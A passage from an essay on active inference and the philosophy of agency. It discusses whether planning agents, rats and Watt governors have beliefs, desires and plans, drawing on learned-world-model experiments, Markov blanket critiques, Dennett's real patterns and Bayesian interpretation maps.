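In all these examples, researchers gave the agent most of its model. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built an agent that starts with untrained neural networks and learns how its environment works from its own experience. They tested it on four standard control problems: swinging a pendulum upright, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-link arm called an acrobot, and balancing a pole on a cart. In each case the agent starts at rest at the bottom and has to build up energy. The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so it gives no guidance until the agent has found the goal once.

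The agent keeps a probability distribution over the weights in the last layer of its networks, which lets it calculate how much a movement would teach it. For its model of how states change, the expected information gain is

$$\frac{d}{2}\ln\big(1 + \phi^{\top} S\, \phi\big),$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions of the hidden state, *φ* describes the current state and action, and *S* shrinks as data accumulate. The gain is small in familiar conditions and larger in unfamiliar ones. At every step, the agent simulates a batch of futures under its current plan, adjusts the plan to lower its expected free energy, takes the first action and starts again.

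Nuijten and de Vries compared it with three established methods. PETS plans with a set of learned models but does not reward exploration, so they also tested a version with an exploration bonus tuned separately for each problem. MBPO and SAC learn a policy instead of planning at each step. They ran each method for ten episodes, or attempts, on each problem and repeated this with ten random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of time spent at the goal in the tenth episode.

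| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 75 | 38 | 21 | 89 |
| Same agent, no information terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| PETS | 0 | 0 | 3 | 42 |
| PETS with tuned bonus | 27 | 33 | 13 | 42 |
| MBPO | 23 | 21 | 2 | 30 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Random actions | 3 | 32 | 3 | 5 |

The pendulum and acrobot results are the most informative. Random actions do almost as well as the full agent on the mountain car, and on the cart-pole they often swing the pole up by accident, so an agent can find the goal there without exploring. The comparison with PETS is slightly less reliable than it appears, because the researchers shrank its networks from three layers of 500 units to three layers of 64 to match those of their own agent.

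Without the information terms, the agent failed because the goal was beyond its planning horizon. Every future it could simulate was equally good, so it had no reason to change its plan and stayed near its starting point. This does not show that utility maximisers in general need an information term, because this agent, like the naive planner in the maze, plans as if it will learn nothing more.

The full agent doesn't anticipate that it will learn either. Its planned actions can respond to the simulated state, but its beliefs about how the environment works stay fixed while it plans, so it counts the information in an unfamiliar region again for every step it plans to spend there. Nuijten and de Vries present the work as a proof of concept. The agent retrains its networks only once every 100 steps, and no method they tried solved a version of the cart-pole problem with walls near the cart.

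This agent is also a less clear case of planning as comparison, because it never scores most of the options. It starts from two plans, improves each with ten small adjustments, and keeps the better one. Each adjustment depends on an estimate of how a slightly different plan would do. This still seems to be planning in the literal sense, since forecasts of different futures determine the action, and people probably don't list every option either.

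### From planning to goals

The usual argument that an agent that plans also has goals relies on a causal theory of action associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this theory, someone acts intentionally when their beliefs and desires both cause the action and make sense of it. A person walks to the kitchen because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is there. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that an active-inference agent meets this description. Its beliefs about hidden states serve as the beliefs, and its prior preferences serve as the desires. Together they determine the expected free energy of each plan, which determines the action.

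Wilson and colleagues set three criteria for agency: the agent acts on its beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from them, and an observer can explain an action by tracing it back to them. The first and third fit the maze agent well. If we make the agent prefer shocks to food, it will read the cue and go to the other arm, although its forecasts for both arms stay the same. If we instead change its belief about what the cue means, it will also go to the other arm, but for a different reason.

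The second criterion is weaker than it sounds. Wilson and colleagues write that the agent always optimises expected free energy, so any apparent irrationality must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model. This makes the agent rational by definition, so even the hungry rat that gave up food to read a panel of useless symbols counts as rational.

They also propose a way of measuring agency, called empowerment, and demonstrate it in a T-maze. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation:

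$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; O).$$

It is high when the agent can bring about many distinguishable outcomes. Their maze resembles the rat's, with arms that trap the agent, but one arm always gives cheese and the other always gives a shock. The agent looks only one step ahead and goes to the cue because it provides one bit of information.

At the start, the agent predicts an even chance of cheese or a shock in either arm, so it has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. If it enters an arm, every later action leads to the same observation, and its empowerment is 0. If it goes to the cue, the three actions lead to three different observations, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploration increases an agent's control even though the agent does not explicitly aim for control.

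That conclusion is reasonable for this maze, but empowerment is a poor measure of whether the agent has goals. Wilson and colleagues call the three values low, intermediate and high agency, yet all three describe the same agent, which keeps its beliefs and preferences when it enters an arm and starts eating cheese. They also deliberately use a version of empowerment that leaves out preferences. They acknowledge that if they counted only the actions the agent would take, a cheese-loving agent would always score 0, because it would have only one thing to do. The values also depend on how one records observations. In a widely used version of the maze that also reports the agent's position, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start, so Wilson and colleagues designed a simpler version.

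They also suggest that as empowerment rises, people who govern AI systems should rely less on external constraints and more on shaping preferences. By that rule, the right way to govern this agent would change when it took one step into an arm. The case for attributing goals to it rests on the causal roles of its beliefs and preferences, and the empowerment results add little.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue more directly for a similar conclusion. They distinguish models of motor control, which need no desires, from models of decision-making, which they think contain desires under another name. Some terms in a decision model identify what the agent desires, and others how strongly. In their simulations, agents leave a dark room for different reasons, such as to find a reward or to gain information. People might ordinarily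 say that each agent wants to leave, but the model shows which reason led it to do so.

### Whether a preference is only a prediction

Active-inference researchers often write as if their agents had no desires. *Hierarchical Active Inference* explains that the approach has no separate representation of incentive value, because the agent's prior beliefs absorb it. In 2013 the philosopher Andy Clark described a possible "desert landscape" of the mind, with "neither goals nor reward signals as such", only predictions. Clark resisted this view, but according to *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, Friston has at least sometimes accepted it. If the view is right, the argument from planning to goals fails, because the agent has beliefs but nothing that functions as a desire.

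Critics reply that no animal could work this way. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that explaining behaviour requires two kinds of state, one that tracks what is probable and one that tracks what is valuable. An animal should revise a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas an unmet desire gives it a reason to change the world. A prediction can do either job, depending on how much confidence, or precision, the brain gives it relative to the senses, but it can't easily do both at once. *Active inference and speech motor control* applies this to movement. To make the tongue move, the brain would have to trust its prediction of where the tongue should be and discount the sensation of where it is. Yet speakers monitor and correct their movements as they go.

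Clark defends the single-state view in *Beyond desire?* (2020), where he argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs and that some of the predictions they shape bring about actions. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, develop the idea that the brain gives certain predictions priority over others. This may explain why a hungry animal acts instead of concluding that it is never fed. It is harder to explain how such an animal learns new values. Junker and colleagues take up an example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which someone predicts that she drinks water when she is thirsty. She must keep that prediction through long periods of thirst, or she will revise it instead of drinking. But she must give it up as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated. To do this with predictions alone, she would need a list of exceptions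 for almost every situation she might meet.

Junker and colleagues argue that the dispute has mixed up two theories. In the older one, which they call optimistic, the agent predicts good outcomes and acts to make the predictions come true. The objection applies to examples of this theory, such as the handwriting arm and the fish that expects the water to feed it. In the newer theory, from about 2015, the agent scores plans by expected free energy and keeps its preferences separate from its forecasts. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue environment. It updates tables A and B as it learns to expect blue everywhere, but its preference for red, stored in table C, remains. Its beliefs and desires are therefore distinct, as the traditional picture associated with David Hume requires.

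This answers the objection for agents like the one in the maze. A state is a desire because of how it affects action and what can change it, so it does not matter that table C contains probabilities. Nuijten and de Vries had a practical reason to keep the same separation. A planner that can adjust its beliefs about how the environment behaves becomes optimistic and favours plans that rely on luck to reach the goal. They therefore hold the forecasts fixed while the agent plans, so that its preferences affect its actions but not its forecasts.

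The separation between beliefs and preferences is less secure when the agent learns its preferences. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) describes a mechanism called Pepper, which updates preferences by Bayes' rule, so the agent comes to prefer whatever it has observed most often. Junker and colleagues compare it to a visitor who orders at random from a menu, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it for life. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. If the same evidence changes beliefs and preferences in the same way, the two will tend to converge, and the original objection applies again.

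Designers usually avoid this problem by fixing the preferences themselves, as Nuijten and de Vries did. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compare four ways of fixing them and note that the choice among them has received hardly any attention. So current agents have states that work like desires, but active inference does not yet have a good account of how an agent might acquire them.

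Another worry is that desire involves feeling. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, observes that an agent can pursue its preferred states without feeling anything, by predicting them and choosing the plan with the lowest expected free energy. He reserves "desire" for the motivation behind deliberate, conscious and emotionally charged decisions. In his terms, the maze agent has motivation but no desires. This is partly a choice of words, since the causal argument includes no claim that the agent feels anything.

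### Planning without commitment

Even if the agent has beliefs and desires, it may lack intentions in Bratman's sense, because the standard agent reconsiders everything at each step. Junker and colleagues consider two candidates for an intention. The first is the intended end state of inductive planning, which they doubt is distinct enough from beliefs and desires to function as an intention. The second is the plan that the agent selects. But this plan is just the best one given the agent's beliefs and preferences at that moment, so identifying it with an intention implies that intentions are nothing more than beliefs and desires. Philosophers disagree about this, and Junker and colleagues do not try to settle the matter.

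Some active-inference agents do take their earlier behaviour into account. An action-unaware agent has no direct record of its own actions and has to infer which plan it has been following. Each candidate plan runs from the start of the task to the end, and its probability is

$$q(a) \propto e^{-F(a)-G(a)},$$

where *F* measures how badly the plan explains the observations so far. This favours the plan already under way over plans that began differently, which looks a little like persistence. However, two plans with the same past and different futures explain those observations equally well. If the rat has walked to the cue, its experience supports "cue, then left" and "cue, then right" to the same degree, whichever of them it had selected at the start. The agent can infer what it has done but has no record of what it had decided to do next.

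The learned-model planner of Nuijten and de Vries comes closer. At each step it starts with two plans, one carried over from the previous step and moved forward by one action, and one new. It chooses the new plan at most 3% of the time. The agent rarely replans from scratch, for a reason that resembles Bratman's. It has time for only a few adjustments before it must act, so it benefits from keeping earlier work. But it revises the old plan at every step, and drops it whenever the new one scores even slightly better.

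A hierarchy might supply more of what is missing. Nuijten and de Vries suggest that a higher unit could set a lower unit's preferences, then wait until the lower unit reached its subgoal or stopped without reaching it. The lower unit would hold an end fixed while it worked out the means. In their preliminary tests, a third level did not learn within 100 episodes, because higher units make fewer decisions and so have less to learn from.

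## The view that the plans belong to the scientist's model

An engineer can read the maze agent's model from its memory, but nobody can read a rat's model that way. A scientist who studies a rat instead writes down a generative model, fits it to the rat's behaviour, and finds that the rat acts as if it were inferring and planning. Instrumentalists about the free energy principle hold that this model, including any plan in it, is only the scientist's tool. They accept that the regularities in the rat's behaviour are real, but deny that a successful description shows that anything inside the rat corresponds to a forecast or a rejected option.

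### Models of organisms and models in organisms

*Living models or life modelled?* (van Es, 2020) distinguishes the models scientists use to understand organisms from the models organisms might use to find their way around. Meteorologists model a hurricane without supposing that the hurricane contains a forecast, and a model of a rat might likewise belong only to the scientist. *Tools for Thought* (van Es, 2021) argues that researchers go wrong when they apply a result about the scientist's model to the organism without a separate argument that the organism uses the model.

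One of his objections is that the realist reading attributes generative models to too many things. If a system had a generative model whenever a scientist could fit one to it, almost everything would have one. Researchers have applied the formalism to the Earth's climate and to enzyme reactions, and *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) treats the wall, rim and handle of a cup as its Markov blanket. Possati describes the free energy principle only as a "descriptive equivalence". A realist who wants to claim more than that about a rat has to identify a relevant difference between the rat and the cup.

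Van Es combines instrumentalism about models with realism about covariation. The width of each ring in a tree varies with that year's rainfall, so a scientist can infer the rainfall from the rings, but the tree doesn't infer anything. A rat's brain activity may likewise vary with the location of food. On this view, the generative model captures a real statistical relation, which the rat's adaptive behaviour brings about.

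This objection works against inferring "it plans" directly from "we can model it as planning", but it does not rule out that some organisms contain a model. In the maze agent, the scientist's model and the system's own model are the same. We would need evidence about rats to tell whether this is also true of a rat.

### Where the patient ends

Theorists have to decide which states belong to a system before they can assign beliefs or plans to it. Under the free energy principle, they do this with Markov blankets. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that this treats a tool for analysing models as a boundary in the world.

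The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify inference in networks of variables. The blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. Anyone who knows the states of all these can ignore the rest of the network when estimating the variable. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Pearl blanket and the supposed physical boundary a Friston blanket.

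They show the difference with the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. A command from the brain can make the same neurons fire. If we take the command as the internal state, the hammer tap falls within the blanket because it also causes one of the command's effects, the firing of those neurons.

Suppose that the command and the tap each have a probability of 0.1, that they are independent, and that the neurons fire if either occurs. If we know the neurons fired, the probability of a command is 0.1/0.19, or 0.53. If we then learn that the doctor used the hammer, that probability falls back to 0.1. The hammer is therefore informative about the command even when we know the neurons fired, so it belongs in the Pearl blanket. But if the blanket is also the patient's physical boundary, the doctor's hammer becomes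 one of the patient's sensory states.

One could object that the network is too coarse, since the hammer affects the neurons only by stretching a muscle. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that there is no obvious place to stop refining it. Where the blanket lies depends on which variables the researcher includes, and researchers choose variables to suit their question.

They find similar choices in a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles in a "primordial soup" form a cluster with what looks like a cell membrane. Friston classed the eight most densely connected particles as internal and counted only electrochemical influences as connections, although the particles also exerted Newtonian forces on each other. Possati's design method makes such choices deliberately. When the physical data fit several kinds of surface, the designer chooses between them based on the requirements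 for the object.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a realist about Friston blankets needs further metaphysical assumptions that do not follow from the mathematics. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, object that a sharp distinction between instrumental and ontological readings neglects the continuum between them. Their objection seems reasonable for a cell, because a statistical boundary that coincides with the cell's membrane is more than a convenience. But in that case our knowledge of the membrane justifies the choice of blanket. The choice also affects whether theorists attribute a given plan to a rat's brain, the whole rat, or the rat and its burrow.

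### The Watt governor as an inferring agent

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. As it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example of good control without representation or computation. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) reformulates the governor in terms of active inference.

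They start from the ordinary physics. Near its steady speed, the engine's speed *v* changes according to

$$\dot v = -\frac{k}{J}\,\sin(\psi_0)\,(\psi-\psi_0),$$

where *ψ* is the angle of the arms, $\psi_0$ is their angle at the steady speed, *J* is the flywheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in speed), and *k* relates the position of the arms to the engine's torque. Suppose that $\psi_0$ is 30 degrees, *k*/*J* is 4 radians per second squared, and the arms are 0.1 radians too high. The engine then loses 0.2 radians per second of speed every second.

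Baltieri and colleagues then write a generative model as if the governor were an agent observing its own arms:

$$\psi = x + z, \qquad x' = -r\,(x-\psi_0) + w.$$

The observed angle is a hidden state *x* plus noise *z*. The hidden state returns to $\psi_0$ at rate *r*, with some further uncertainty *w*. If *μ* is the agent's estimate of *x*, its variational free energy near equilibrium is

$$F = \tfrac12\big[\pi_z(\psi-\mu)^2 + \pi_w r^2(\mu-\psi_0)^2\big] + \text{constant},$$

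where $\pi_z$ and $\pi_w$ are the precisions, or inverse variances, of *z* and *w*. The first term draws the estimate towards the observed angle, and the second draws it towards $\psi_0$.

The derivation now needs two assumptions. The first is that *r* is very large, which fixes the estimate at $\psi_0$. Even with *r* at only 10 and equal precisions, the estimate would move just 1% of the way from $\psi_0$ towards the observed angle. Since the estimate no longer moves, the agent can lower its free energy only by acting:

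$$\dot a = -\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial a}\,\pi_z\,(\psi-\psi_0).$$

The other assumption sets the precision $\pi_z$ equal to *k*/*J* and the effect of action on the angle equal to $\sin(\psi_0)$. This makes the equation for action identical to the engine's. With the numbers above, a prediction error of 0.1, a precision of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.5 again give a change of −0.2.

The match is exact, but it depends on some odd identifications. The governor's confidence in its senses is inversely proportional to the inertia of the engine's flywheel, which is part of the governor's environment, so fitting a flywheel with twice the inertia halves that confidence. Evidence also never changes the governor's belief about the angle, because the estimate stays at $\psi_0$ wherever the arms are, and the same constant is also its goal.

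Baltieri and colleagues write that looking for this generative model inside a governor would be "simply a category mistake", because the uncertainties in it belong to an observer. They compare it to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves. They also point out that one could instead treat the engine as an agent that acts to control its observations of the governor. Friston and colleagues used a difference in noise to break a similar symmetry for the fish, but the physical equations for the governor and engine contain no noise.

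The exercise shows that a system can regulate something and fit an inferential description without containing a model. It shows much less about planning, because the governor responds only to the present angle of its arms and has only one course of action at any moment. It therefore lacks the detachment from the present that Corcoran and colleagues require for cognition, so they could accept the whole analysis and still hold that some animals plan.

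An instrumentalist can extend the argument to expected free energy. The derivation for conservative particles applies whatever is inside them, so following a path with low expected free energy is no better evidence of an inner plan than having low variational free energy is of an inner belief. That seems right, but it only removes one argument for inner plans. If a rat goes out of its way to read a cue, something in the rat produces the detour. The claim that this mechanism involves no model needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does.

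### What follows from an idealisation

Scientific realists hold that science can reasonably aim at true or approximately true descriptions of the world, including the parts nobody can observe. Instrumentalists treat theories as tools for predicting and organising what we observe. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson accuse van Es, Bruineberg and others of the "literalist fallacy" of inferring instrumentalism from the fact that models based on the free energy principle do not literally match their targets. Physicists use the Carnot engine, the perfectly reversible engine of thermodynamics, to work out how efficient real engines can be, even though no real engine is a Carnot engine.

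They distinguish idealisation, which deliberately simplifies or distorts, from approximation, which describes something inexactly. They regard variational free energy as an idealisation, like a frictionless plane. Organisms do not literally minimise it, but scientists can study how a model minimises it to learn how organisms stay in their usual states, such as a body temperature near 36.5°C. They treat inference as a case of approximation, following the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who argues that a brain literally performs approximate inference if its states come close to those that exact inference would produce, whether or not it computes with probabilities.

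The charge of fallacy is logically sound, since we can still learn something true from an idealised model. But it only partly applies to Bruineberg and colleagues. They argue mainly from the fact that a blanket's location depends on the modeller's choices, and their conclusion applies only to people who are already realists. Kirchhoff and colleagues answer that every model needs interpretation, even a scale model of a bridge, and that interpretation need not be arbitrary. This is true, but they would still have to explain why one choice of boundary is better than another.

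The two sides also agree on more than their labels suggest. Van Es calls the generative model "merely a scientific construct that captures real statistical relations in the world", and Kirchhoff and colleagues say that they agree, but add that the model resembles the organism in relevant respects. Whether the model's plans can be attributed to the organism depends on which respects these are. Kirchhoff and colleagues take a model's neurons and reflex arcs literally and its free energy as an abstraction, but they don't say how to take its plans.

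In a 2019 study they cite, Thomas Parr and others, including Friston, recorded people's eye movements and brain activity during a visual search task and compared several models of what their brains might be doing. The coupling between two attention networks changed as the search went on. Parr and his co-authors call this consistent with the idea that the connections encode beliefs about "what I would see if I looked there". Such a belief is close to what planning as comparison requires, because it concerns an action the person may not take. But consistency is weak support, and Baltieri and colleagues complain that most evidence for generative models in the brain is of this kind. The coupling could also change in a brain that had learned where to look without forecasting what it would see there.

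Kirchhoff (2025), in *The Idealized Mind*, takes idealisation further. He writes that, just as ideal gases do not exist, "the brain does not literally compute" and neurons do not send messages. On his view, representation and computation are devices that scientists use to explain and predict. The publisher nevertheless describes the book as a defence of scientific realism. Drayson, in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, says its boldest claim is that some scientific theories are neither true nor false. If a theory of planning were like this, the statement that a rat compares two routes would describe an idealised rat, and we would need another reason to apply it to a real one.

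### Exact at a suitable scale

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston responds to the book with the joke about a physicist whose solution to a dairy farmer's problem works only for spherical cows in a vacuum. He asks whether the free energy principle relies on spherical cows, and answers "yes and no". Treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity describes its motion exactly, he says, but someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. He argues that inference can likewise describe the brain exactly at the scale of whole populations of neurons. "As if" then refers to a mathematical equivalence, which "licences a teleological or functionalist interpretation" of any brain at that scale.

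In a footnote he admits that applications of the principle use several standard approximations. He suggests that these may be part of the brain's own inference, because a system that minimises free energy also keeps its model simple and so looks as if it is approximating. But the instrumentalist objects to moving the simplifications from the scientist's model into the brain, as this suggestion does.

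In the Brains Blog's *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law of equal heights. Under this law, a ball that rolls down one slope climbs a facing slope to its starting height if there is no friction. The law is valid in an idealised model, and he thinks being valid in the same way does not discredit the free energy principle.

Describing the moon as a perfect sphere is only an approximation, because the moon is slightly lopsided and this measurably affects its orbit. But suppose that the equivalence between neural activity and inference is exact. We can then read the neurons' activity as inference, or read the inference as a compact description of that activity. Friston says that the equivalence "lends itself to multiple interpretations". It is compatible with the teleological reading but gives no reason to prefer it. If it did, we would also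 have to say that Watt governors and thermostats have purposes.

The comparison with the moon also supports only part of the argument. An astronomer who ignores the moon's craters still describes it by its position and velocity, which are properties it really has. Describing neurons as inferring leaves out detail too, but it also adds beliefs and purposes. The success of a coarser description can justify omitting detail, but it cannot justify these additions.

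A functionalist would reply that nothing has been added, because a belief is whatever state plays the role of a belief. This is probably the best defence of Friston's position, but it requires evidence that states in the brain play the right roles. An engineer can change the maze agent's beliefs and preferences separately, but nobody can do this for the governor, because $\psi_0$ is both. Researchers would have to intervene on brains to find out whether a brain is more like the maze agent or the governor.

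### Purpose without an internal model

Some critics of internal models still think that organisms have purposes. Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, imagines standing under a shower that is much too hot. If the brain only tested hypotheses, it could conclude that the shower is too hot and keep collecting evidence for this. To explain why anyone gets out, a theory also has to explain why being scalded is bad.

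One such account comes from cybernetics, the study of control systems. It holds that action serves to keep variables such as body temperature within the limits the body needs. Bruineberg objects that this explains only purposes connected with those variables, so it would explain leaving the shower better than it explains practising the piano. He prefers an enactive account, in which purposes arise from an organism's skilled dealings with the opportunities for action in its surroundings. The aim is to explain purposive action without bringing in goals from outside the theory, whereas the designer of the maze agent brings them in by filling in a table of preferences.

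Enactivists explain behaviour by an organism's body, its surroundings and its history of interaction with them. Van Es adopts this approach and keeps the free energy principle as a source of statistical detail. In a chapter written with Kirchhoff, he examines the enactive concept of autonomy, or "precarious operational closure". In a living cell, for example, the metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism's ingredients together. The cell decays if these processes stop, whereas a pebble stays in one piece without doing anything. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the mathematics of the free energy principle can capture how such a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, but not its precariousness.

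This gives a principled account of what a rat has that a cup lacks. A rat that stops eating dies, so food matters to the rat itself. The speed of a steam engine matters to the mill owner but not to the governor, which is in no danger if the engine runs slowly. This account does not depend on where a theorist draws a Markov blanket, or on whether the rat has a model of the future.

This account explains having goals better than it explains planning, because plans often concern things that are absent. Van Es argues that an organism's attunement to its surroundings can explain behaviour directed at absent things without any representation of them. His pet rabbit sometimes waits at the spot in the kitchen where he usually fetches its food, and a long history of feeding might explain this without the rabbit forecasting anything. The argument is less convincing when someone compares two routes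 to a city they have never visited, since their history includes neither route. An enactivist could point out that the traveller uses a map, which is outside the head, but the map still represents both routes, including the one the traveller will reject.

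## The view that goals exist relative to an interpretation

Instrumentalists hold that the plans in a model of a rat belong to the scientist. Other theorists agree that nobody has to describe a rat as an agent, but they stress that the facts about the rat limit which descriptions will work. They see attributing a goal as a little like translating a text. The translator may have several good translations to choose from, but most strings of words do not translate the text at all.

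### Patterns in what a system does

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a system's behavior. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it believes and wants, and predict that it will act accordingly. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether the beliefs and desires we attribute this way are real.

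Dennett begins with a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars takes far fewer, and still saves space if a few dots are wrong and we have to list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

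Goals can be patterns of this kind. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to one fixed rule, and one could in principle arrange trillions of them into a computer that plays chess against itself. Anyone who knows the rule can predict every cell with certainty, but only after an enormous calculation. Someone who realises that the cells form a chess computer can instead look for white's best move and predict that the computer will play it. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly, but it saves nearly all the work. So it can be worth attributing a goal even to a system whose physics we know completely.

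Dennett also thinks that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella's beliefs and desires differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they disagree about some important cases, and each treats their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

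The philosopher John Searle rejected this approach. He distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of a thirsty person, who wants water whatever anyone else thinks, from the as-if intentionality of a lawn that we call thirsty because it is dry. He argued that if as-if descriptions were enough for a mind, water running downhill would count as trying to reach the bottom. Dennett can reply that talk of trying doesn't make the water any easier to predict, but this doesn't answer Searle's main point. Searle connected intrinsic intentionality with consciousness, and we can't tell whether Ella is conscious from a pattern that helps us predict her. He also recognised a derived kind of intentionality, which words and maps get from the people who use them. The maze agent's table of preferences probably has this derived kind.

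### Utilities inferred from choices

Decision theorists have a similar dispute about utility. A representation theorem proves that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version, the options are lotteries with known probabilities. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries, and the ranking must contain no cycles or sudden jumps as the probabilities change. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion must not change which of the two the person prefers.

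Suppose a rat prefers food to getting nothing and getting nothing to a shock, and is indifferent between getting nothing and an even gamble on food or a shock. If we give food a utility of +2 and a shock −2, getting nothing must have a utility of 0. If the rat were indifferent only when the gamble offered a 75% chance of food, getting nothing would have a utility of 1. Once we choose a zero point and a unit, the rat's choices determine all the utilities. Leonard Savage proved a version of this result that also derives the chooser's probabilities, so both beliefs and desires come from preferences alone.

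A representation theorem of this kind leaves the unit of the preferences open, but in active inference their scale affects how much an agent will give up for information. The theorem therefore cannot fully determine such an agent's preferences.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes two readings of utilities and degrees of belief. On the mentalistic reading, which most philosophers adopt, they are psychologically real. On the behaviouristic reading, which most economists adopt, they only represent the agent's preferences. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing what people do, but that we need the behaviouristic one when the theory is about what people ought to do.

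The utility of food can explain a rat's choices if it is a state of the rat, but not if it merely summarises those choices. A representation theorem does not establish that such a state exists, since a rat with suitable reflexes would also meet the theorem's conditions. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should read the preferences in decision models behaviourally. On that reading, the explanation has to come from something besides the utility function. This problem does not arise for the maze agent, because its preferences are in its memory before it chooses anything.

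### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Representation theorems leave out what goes on inside the chooser. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider a system whose workings we know and ask when we can consistently interpret its states as beliefs. They call the system a "machine", which is a set of states and a rule, possibly random, for moving between them when an input arrives.

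An interpretation map $\psi$ assigns a probability distribution over hidden causes to each state of the machine. The theorist also supplies a model, $p(x',o \mid x)$, of how hidden causes change and produce inputs. If the machine can move from state *m* to state *m′* on receiving input *o*, the belief assigned to *m′* must be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

$$\psi_{m'}(x') = \frac{\sum_x p(x',o \mid x)\,\psi_m(x)}{\sum_{x,x''} p(x'',o \mid x)\,\psi_m(x)}.$$

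One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for each head and down by one for each tail. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins someone is tossing, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. When the counter is at *k*, the map assigns the first coin a probability of $1/(1+3^{-k})$, which is 0.5 at zero, 0.75 at one and 0.9 at two. If the counter is at one and the next toss is a head, Bayes' rule gives (0.75 × 0.75)/(0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), or 0.9, which is the probability the map assigns at the counter's new state, two.

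The interpretation remains consistent even if the coin is actually fair and the beliefs are therefore mistaken, because consistency depends only on how the machine responds to inputs, not on the real environment.

The same machine can satisfy the condition under more than one interpretation. For example, we can interpret a machine that keeps separate totals of heads and tails as estimating the bias of a coin that might have any bias. But the difference between its totals behaves exactly like the counter, so we can also interpret the machine as choosing between the same two coins. Virgo and colleagues conclude that nobody could tell from the machine's dynamics which interpretation is correct.

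### A toy mouse with two states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and a goal. The theorist now proposes a partially observable Markov decision process, complete with rewards, and an interpretation map. The machine counts as solving this problem if it passes two tests. Its assigned beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires, given its actions, and its action in every state must be the best one for the belief assigned to that state. If $\omega(m)$ is the machine's action in state *m* and $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, this means

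$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi_m).$$

Biehl and Virgo propose using the word "agent" for the machine and the decision problem together. The machine never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

A toy mouse with two internal states, L and R, can illustrate both tests. At each step a lamp flashes on the left or the right. A left flash puts the mouse in state L and a right flash puts it in state R, whatever its previous state. In state L it enters the left arm of a maze, and in state R it enters the right arm.

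We could propose that someone puts food in a random arm before each flash, that the lamp flashes on the correct side 90% of the time, and that the mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding food. The map assigns state L a 90% belief that the food is on the left, and state R a 10% belief. The probability that the food is on the left and the lamp flashes left is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the food is on the right and the lamp flashes left is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After a left flash, the belief that the food is on the left should be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, which matches the map. The same calculation works for a right flash.

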